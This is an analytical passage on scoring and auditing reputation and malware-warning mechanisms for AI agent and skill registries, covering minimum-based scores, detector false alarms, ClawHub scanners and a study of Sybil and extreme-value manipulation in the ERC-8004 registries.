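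These rules leave a gap, because none of them covers an agent with a reputation of 900 and a threat level of 2 (a suspicious pattern). They also overlap, because an agent with a reputation of 500 and a threat level of 4 meets the conditions for both restriction and rejection.

The two records are also not fully separate, because every threat signal includes a change to the agent's reputation score. If a false warning takes 100 points from an agent with 750, the agent falls into the restricted band and could stay there even after someone disproves the warning. The draft's interface has a function for submitting threat signals but none for withdrawing them. Who may change reputation scores is still an open question. Safeguards under discussion include requiring several signatures and confiscating the deposits of those who misbehave.

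Agent Health Monitor is a service that has scored about 20,000 agents' wallets. In the public discussion of the draft, its operator suggested publishing a confidence level beside each score, as Cairn does, so that a program would not have to reject a newcomer as if it had misbehaved.

### What taking the minimum guarantees

A theorem Prost published in November 2026 gives conditions under which taking the minimum of several signals limits the gain from manipulation. It assumes that each trick an attacker can use raises some signals and lowers others, and that using a trick twice as much doubles its effects and the resources it requires. It also assumes that all signals share one scale and that the attacker knows the effect of every trick.

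Suppose a registry measures how much praise an account receives and how trustworthy its endorsers are. Each fake endorsement is free, adds 3 points to praise and subtracts 4 from trustworthiness. If an account scores 40 for praise and 68 for trustworthiness without fake endorsements, the lower of its two scores is 40. Four fake endorsements bring both scores to 52, raising the minimum by 12 points, but a fifth reduces it to 48. An account that starts with 50 on both gains nothing, because the first fake endorsement already lowers its minimum.

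An average with 70% of its weight on praise would rise by 0.9 points with every fake endorsement, so the attacker would have no reason to stop. With equal weights, it would fall by half a point each time. An average is therefore safe only if the designer picks suitable weights, which requires knowing what every trick does. The minimum works without that knowledge, provided suitable weights exist. In symbols, if C_ij is the effect of one unit of trick i on signal j, and c_i is the trick's cost, there must be weights w_j that add up to 1, none of them negative, with

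Σ_j C_ij w_j ≤ c_i for every trick i.

If such weights exist, an account that games the minimum can gain at most the gap between its highest and lowest honest signals, which is 28 points in the example. If they don't, some mix of tricks raises every signal by more than it costs, and the gain has no limit. For example, a second free trick that added 5 points to trustworthiness and took 2 from praise would make the gain unlimited, because using each trick once raises both signals by a point.

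Real signals level off, so in practice an "unlimited" gain grows only until the linear model stops being accurate. For nonlinear systems, Prost proves only a weaker result about small amounts of manipulation, and does not claim that the proposed publishing system meets the condition. The theorem also does not cover attacks that improve an account's rank by harming a rival, which are the main danger with false warnings.

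### Ranking merit and screening for integrity

Prost's first design scored each account by the lowest of its ten rankings, and it worked badly even without attackers. An inactive newcomer placed at the 89th percentile, ahead of a strong, established researcher at the 75th. One cause was that the design ranked honest accounts on signals such as reading speed, where they differ mostly by chance, so an account's lowest ranking often reflected bad luck.

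The revised design ranks authors by merit, meaning recognition from independent readers, and uses integrity signals only as screens. An account scores 1 on a screen unless it falls in the lowest 2% for that signal, and its final score is the lowest of its merit and screen scores. The newcomer drops to the 27th percentile and the researcher rises to the 89th. A registry can treat malware scans the same way, since passing one should not lift a tool above others that also passed.

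Prost compared this rule with three others on the same simulated attacks. The table shows how many percentage points of rank an established author of median quality gained or lost, before deducting the cost of the attack. The last column shows how closely each rule's ranking of honest accounts matched their quality, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Rule | 50 generated papers | 400 Sybil endorsements | 400 endorsements from a collusion ring | Correlation with quality |
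|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum with screens | −52.6 | −58.5 | −58.5 | 0.51 |
| Average | −14.1 | +15.8 | −11.6 | 0.62 |
| Geometric mean | −34.8 | −39.1 | −54.7 | 0.57 |
| Merit only | +6.3 | +34.3 | +39.4 | 0.56 |

The minimum penalised these attacks most heavily but ranked honest accounts least accurately. When recognition was a weaker guide to quality, the minimum's correlation fell to 0.31, compared with 0.49 for the average. The geometric mean, which multiplies the signals together, also made every attack in the comparison lose rank, and it ranked honest accounts better than the minimum did, so these results do not show that the minimum is the best rule.

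About 15% of honest accounts also failed at least one screen, but most of these already had a merit score below the score the screens gave them, so the screens lowered the final score of only 7% of honest accounts. Around 5% lost enough rank to be sent to a human examiner. Prost assumes that examiners clear nine out of ten of these, in which case the system wrongly punishes 0.5% of honest accounts.

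The system rarely settled criticism, mainly because few people read poor papers. Settlement required at least ten independent readers, but by the deadline a criticised paper had an average of 1.4, against 79 for an endorsed one. Hiding the criticism from the ranking made no difference. When Prost reserved 15% of all reading for criticised papers, 81% of criticisms still went unsettled, and the ranking of honest authors became less accurate. A malware warning is easier to settle because an inspector can examine a tool that nobody uses, but the registry has to pay for the inspection.

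### False alarms

Giving security warnings a veto makes false alarms more damaging, because a competitor who can trigger one may remove a harmless rival at once. Detectors also raise many false alarms when nobody is manipulating them. Suppose 100 of 10,000 tools are malicious, and a detector catches 95% of them but also flags 2% of the harmless ones. It flags 95 malicious tools and 198 harmless ones, so only about 32% of its warnings are correct.

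Requiring two detectors to agree greatly reduces false alarms if their errors are independent. Both would wrongly flag the same harmless tool only 0.04% of the time, or about four tools. They would both catch about 90 of the malicious tools, so about 10% would be missed.

| Rule for flagging a tool | Malicious tools flagged | Harmless tools flagged | Warnings that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 95 | 198 | 32% |
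| Either of two independent detectors | nearly 100 | 392 | 20% |
| Both of two independent detectors | 90 | 4 | 96% |
| Both, with half of each one's false alarms from a shared list | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| Both, where the second copies the first | 95 | 198 | 32% |

The last two rows cover detectors that share a source. Suppose both import a list of suspected malware that wrongly includes 1% of harmless tools, while their other errors remain independent. Agreement between them removes only about half of the false alarms. If the second detector repeats the first one's findings, agreement removes none. A competitor who gets a false entry onto the shared list can also trigger both detectors. Warnings, like ratings, therefore need a record of their origin so that the registry does not count the same evidence twice.

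Requiring two independent detectors to agree also helps malware makers, who need to fool only one. A registry can reduce this risk by blocking a tool when both detectors flag it and inspecting it when only one does. In the example, inspectors would examine about 398 tools to find nine or ten malicious ones.

Pausing these tools during the inspection may be worthwhile even though only 2.4% are malicious. Suppose a one-day pause costs a harmless tool's users $500, and a malicious tool does $50,000 of damage in a day. On average, each pause then prevents about $1,200 of damage and costs users about $490. A permanent block on the same evidence would be much harder to justify. The registry could refuse to pause a tool twice on the same evidence, so that a competitor can't keep a rival offline with repeated complaints.

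### Scanners that look for different things

Real scanners may agree far less often than the detectors in this example. ClawHub, the registry of skills for AI agents, uses three scanners. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) found that at least one of them had flagged 35,600 of 67,453 skill versions, or 52.8%. SkillSpector flagged 48.7% of all versions, while VirusTotal flagged 7.75%. Taneja and Weber (2026), in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, draw on the same measurements, in which 81.9% of the flagged versions were flagged by only one scanner and 0.69% by all three. ClawHub would block more than half of its skill versions if one flag were enough, but only about 250 if all three were required.

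*After the Party* (2026), a separate study of ClawHub, found a similar pattern. At least one scanner flagged 24,148 of the 61,990 listings, and all three flagged 446. Only about 51% of VirusTotal's flags were correct by the study's reference standard, the lowest share of the three scanners. Most flags were also mild. A scanner based on a language model labelled 22,862 listings "suspicious" and one "malicious", so a registry that inspected "suspicious" listings and blocked only "malicious" ones would block only one listing based on that scanner's results.

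The scanners disagree partly because they look for different things. VirusTotal looks for known malware, the second scanner for dangerous patterns in code, and SkillSpector for skills with excessive capabilities. A flag from only one of them may therefore be correct. Requiring two scanners to agree makes sense only if both can detect the same danger.

Some risks depend on who uses the tool. Taneja and Weber found 705 skills, 506 of them from a single publisher, that every scanner and ClawHub's final review had rated clean. But the skills appeared to tell agents to do things that many organisations prohibit, such as downloading a script and running it immediately. In a manual check of 100 of these skills, 92 did contain such an instruction, and none of the 92 showed signs of malice. A two-person startup might accept this behaviour while a bank forbids it. A remote publisher's warning is more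 useful if it describes what the tool does, because each relying party can then apply its own rules.

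## Auditing a mechanism in use

After a registry's operators have chosen a formula, a set of weights and a rule for warnings, they still need to check how these perform on real reports. An audit should cover the score that relying parties use, including their filters, because a formula that is safe on filtered reports may be easy to manipulate on raw ones. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, a 2026 study of a live agent registry by Xiong, Li and colleagues, sets four conditions that a score must meet before anyone relies on it, and each can serve as a test. An audit also needs a fifth test, for harm to honest newcomers, because many repairs that help a score pass the first four make it harder for a new agent to get started.

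1. Check that reports are comparable. List the unit, range and meaning of every number that goes into one score, and ask whether two raters with the same experience would send the same number.
2. Check that a few false reports cannot move the score far. Add false reports to a copy of the data and count how many it takes to change a decision, such as whether to list a tool. This can happen well before the formula reaches its breakdown point.
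3. Check that each report rests on a real interaction. Trace a random sample of reports to receipts or logs that the rater could not have written alone. For a paid service, the payer should be the rater, the payee should be the subject, and the payment should come before the report.
4. Check that manipulation costs more than it earns. Multiply the number of false reports found in the second test by the full price of each, including names, receipts and lost deposits. Compare the total with what an attacker would gain.
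5. Measure the harm to honest newcomers. Enter some harmless new subjects and record how many the registry lists, how long this takes and how many it wrongly flags. Repeat the test after every change to the rules.

### The ERC-8004 registries

ERC-8004 is a draft standard for registering and rating AI agents on Ethereum and compatible blockchains. One of its three registries, the identity registry, gives each agent a token that points to a file describing the agent and how to reach it. Singh (2026), in *What is ERC-8004?*, warns that an owner can sell this token, which transfers the agent's reputation to the buyer.

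Any account except the agent's owner and operators can rate an agent with a number in the reputation registry, adding up to two free-form labels, called tags, and an optional link to a longer file. An agent can use the validation registry to ask a named validator to check a particular piece of work, for instance by rerunning the task. The validator answers with a number from 0 to 100.

The standard leaves most of the scoring to outside services. The reputation registry returns the average rating from a list of raters, but the relying party has to supply the list. The relying party must also choose the tags, decide which raters are credible and look for Sybil identities, or find a service that does these things.

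Xiong and colleagues collected the records on the Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain (BSC) and Base blockchains from the registries' launch to 13 May 2026. They found no validation registry in operation, so their results cover only identity and reputation.

| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
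| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Raters | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Ratings with no evidence of interaction | 98.7% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Median cost of moving a score past 90 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
| Raters flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings from flagged raters | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings after removal | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

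Most registered agents were placeholders, and 49,187 of them had the same description of an AI trading agent. The number of registrations is therefore a poor measure of how many agents are available for work.

### Mixed scales and extreme values

The ratings fail the first test because the standard lets the same field hold a score, a yes-or-no answer, a response time or revenue in dollars. On Base, 764 values were above 100, and 730 of those were revenues. Even ratings with the same tag could use different scales. Half of the 19 Ethereum ratings tagged "review" were 4 or lower, while others went up to 100, so some raters apparently scored out of 5 and others out of 100. An agent with perfect ratings of 1 for being reachable, 5 out of 5 for a review and 100 out of 100 for personality would average about 35.

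The plain average also fails the second test. If an agent has n ratings with a mean of m, one more rating v changes the mean to (nm + v)/(n + 1). To reach a target τ, an attacker solves for v:

v = (n + 1)τ − nm.

The most-rated agent in the study had 1,552 ratings with a mean of 99.9. To bring its score down to zero, an attacker would submit

1,553 × 0 − 1,552 × 99.9 ≈ −155,045.

The registry accepts positive or negative values as large as 10^38, so a single record can outweigh all the honest ratings an agent could realistically collect.

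Limiting ratings to the range from 0 to 100 would block this attack, but an attacker could still push the same agent's mean below 90 with 171 ratings of zero, which would cost about 46 cents at the median price on Base. Using the median instead of the mean would raise the number of false ratings needed to about 1,552 and the cost to about $4.19. One account could submit them all, since the registry sets no limit per rater. On Base, one rater had rated the same agent 1,181 times. A better formula therefore needs to limit each rater's influence, which works only if there is some obstacle to creating more raters.

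### Missing evidence and cheap attacks

Almost no ratings linked to a payment or a task. Raters might have left out the evidence, so Xiong and colleagues also checked whether each rater on Base had ever sent the type of payment used by x402, the automatic payment protocol. They found that 93.8% had not, and that these raters had submitted 94.9% of the ratings.

Some of these raters may still have used the agents they rated, since an agent may be free or a customer may pay in another way. In the standard's discussion thread, *ERC-8004*, one developer describes companies whose payments a custodian signs, so a real customer's payment can appear under the custodian's key. The results show that a relying party cannot verify most of the ratings, which is enough to fail the third test, but they don't show that most are invented.

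The fourth test compares costs with gains. On Base, the median cost of moving an agent's score across a threshold of 90 was $0.0027. Agents there had received a median of $0.70 in payments, about 259 times as much, and a mean of $16.74. These payment figures cover only agents to whom Xiong and colleagues could attribute at least one payment. They exclude payments to wallets shared by several agents and payments through an escrow service, which holds the money until the job is done.

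An agent's past income also doesn't measure an attacker's profit. But at these medians, an attack would break even if it brought in about 0.4% of that income, so the conclusion doesn't depend on a precise profit estimate. An attacker may have nothing to gain from an agent with no paying customers.

Both the extreme-value attack and the $0.0027 price apply to an average that includes every rater, which the standard warns against using. An attacker's rating has no effect on a relying party that counts only raters it knows. The study measures how little it costs to manipulate the unfiltered average, but does not report how often a relying party lost money by using it.

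### Tracing raters to a shared funder

A new blockchain account normally needs some currency to pay transaction fees. Xiong and colleagues identified the account that first sent each rater this currency, then that account's first funder, and so on. They flagged raters whose funding traced back to the same source, even when the raters were on different blockchains. They excluded smart contracts, which are programs on the blockchain, as funders because many unrelated people may use the same one.

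This exclusion does not remove every shared service. Exchanges often pay many customers from one ordinary account, so the method could group strangers who bought their first coins at the same exchange. Suppose 76 unrelated people, as many as there were raters on BSC, each use one of 20 equally popular exchanges, and each exchange pays from a single account. About 98% of them would share a first funder with someone else in the group. A high flag rate on its own is therefore weak evidence of collusion.

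Agent platforms could cause the same problem. An account associated with one platform, Nookplot, registered 6,975 agents and transferred 6,909 of them to different addresses. If a platform like this also sends its users a little money for fees, those users will all have the same first funder.

The study's appendices describe how groups of raters behaved but do not test how often the method flags unrelated people. Some of the behaviour is hard to explain without coordination. On BSC, 20 accounts with a shared funder submitted 21,863 ratings of 312 agents, about three-quarters of all ratings on that blockchain. They gave a score of 70 in 73% of those ratings and submitted 6,295 ratings in their busiest 24 hours. On Base, 80 accounts each gave ten scores of 100, and 79 of them made no further transactions. But those 80 accounts received their first money through a smart contract, a funding source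 that the flagging rule excludes. This is good evidence of collusion on Base, and it also suggests that the rule misses some colluders.

The few ratings with payment evidence are harder to interpret. On Base, 770 ratings included a claimed proof of payment, and the method flagged 713 of them. Xiong and colleagues point out that nobody verifies these claims, so a rater can enter anything. However, 669 ratings included an x402 payment identifier, and 668 of those identifiers matched real payments into one marketplace's escrow account. Since only 57 of the 770 ratings were not flagged, at least 611 flagged ratings included the identifier of a real payment.

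The raters behind these payments could be real customers funded by the marketplace or an exchange. They could also be colluders who hired their own agents or copied identifiers from other people's payments. An auditor could detect copying by checking whether the payer and rater were the same account, but would need evidence about the work to tell real customers from colluders who hired their own agents.

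An auditor could also estimate the method's false alarms by applying it to 3,073 randomly chosen Base accounts that have never rated an agent. If it also grouped about 90% of these accounts, the 90.6% figure for raters would be no evidence of coordination. The auditor should then repeat the analysis without known exchange and platform accounts, and see how many of the remaining groups also share scores, tags and timing.

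### The effect of removing flagged ratings

After removing everything submitted by flagged raters, Xiong and colleagues found that 15.8% of rated agents on Ethereum, 77.9% on BSC and 86.8% on Base had no ratings left. These shares are too high if the method flagged many unrelated people, and too low if it missed many groups like the 80 accounts on Base.

Among agents that still had ratings after the flagged ones were removed, the flagged ratings had raised the median agent's score by 11.0 points on Ethereum but lowered it by 9.1 on BSC and 0.2 on Base. The scores still mix incompatible scales, so it is unclear how much of each change reflects opinions about the agents.

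An agent may also have had no part in obtaining the ratings. On Base, flagged raters had rated between 94% and 98.5% of the rated agents in every category, including those with no description file. This looks more like automated mass rating than a campaign for particular agents. A relying party should therefore treat an agent that loses all its ratings as unknown, without counting the loss against it. Counting each group of linked accounts as one rater, instead of deleting its ratings, would preserve some information if the group were a monitoring service that used several accounts.

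Strict filtering would do badly on the fifth test. *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, a separate count on Ethereum, found that about 95% of agents had no client feedback and that only 179 had feedback from two or more clients. In the data of Xiong and colleagues, a relying party that accepted only agents with a rating that claimed proof of payment would have accepted at most two agents on Ethereum and none on BSC. Many of the excluded agents are placeholders, but the rule would also exclude every honest newcomer. On Base, removing flagged feedback would erase all ratings for 3,528 of the 4,495 rated agents that have a valid file and a service. The study does not estimate how many of these agents are honest, so a relying party that used this filter would need another way to admit newcomers, such as small trial jobs.

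### Was the registry meant to supply a score?

Defenders of the standard can reply that it was never presented as providing a finished score. An earlier version of Ethereum's *ERC-8004* specification acknowledges that Sybil identities can inflate reputations. It describes the protocol's contribution as making signals public in a common format, with others expected to build reputation systems on them. Singh likewise argues that the standard was never claimed to make reputations impossible to fake.

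Outside scorers can repair some of the problems with an unfiltered average, and a few already try. QuickNode (2026) counts only ratings between 0 and 100 that have an approved tag and that the rater has not withdrawn. *ERC-8004 Explorer* describes QuickNode's overall score as a weighted average of feedback, validation, resistance to Sybil identities and reliability. Strong feedback can therefore offset weak resistance to Sybil identities, so this score needs its own audit.

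The reply is less convincing on evidence and comparability. A scorer can discard ratings with no link to an interaction, but it cannot recover a link that nobody recorded. Ratings stored in a common format can also still mean different things. SATI's *Agent Reputation Guide* suggests converting one star to 20 out of 100 and two stars to 40. Another catalogue could reasonably convert one star to zero instead, and a scorer that saw only the numbers could not tell which conversion a catalogue had used.

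### Recommendations and later changes

Xiong and colleagues recommend a public list that gives each tag a unit, a range and a direction, with the registry rejecting values outside the range. They also recommend that the standard define one overall rating on a fixed scale. They propose a median or trimmed mean as the default summary, limiting each rater's influence and giving more weight to agents with several raters who can show evidence.

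They would require every rating to refer to a payment or task that others can verify. If that is impractical at first, the registry should at least count ratings with and without evidence separately. They also want influence to cost more as the stakes rise, such as by requiring deposits that raters lose if a rating is successfully disputed, although deposits can also deter honest critics. They recommend a standard test of whether an agent is live, and a default Sybil filter with caps on each funder and each group of linked accounts. The funder caps would need exceptions for exchanges and platforms, or all the customers of one exchange or platform would have to share a single small allowance.

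These changes would partly restore two features of earlier drafts. In the first draft of *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025), an agent authorised a client to leave feedback when it accepted the client's task. The later version from Ethereum kept this rule and limited scores to between 0 and 100. The January 2026 version, according to *ERC-8004 Trustless Agents Reference Implementation*, uses positive or negative numbers with adjustable decimals, and the live registry no longer requires authorisation. Anyone can now report a bad experience, real or invented, without the agent's permission. The old rule did not fully prevent false feedback either, because an operator could authorise its own Sybil identities.

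Xiong and colleagues sent their findings to the standard's proposers and revised the paper after the proposers replied. In September 2026, Singh still described the standard as a draft that let all accounts except those of the agent's owner and operators submit ratings without proof. The official deployment did not include the validation registry because its designers had withdrawn it to rework with specialists in secure hardware.

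Developers are also proposing additions that leave the existing registries in place. *ERC-8294* would let a network of validators do the job of a single validator. In the discussion thread, the developer of AgentBond proposes that agents deposit money to compensate clients if the work fails. Scores would reflect completed payments and lost deposits. An operator could inflate its agent's score by hiring the agent itself, although the developer says nobody can fake such a record because every entry is a real transaction. An auditor would therefore still have to check who the clients were and whether the agent did any work.
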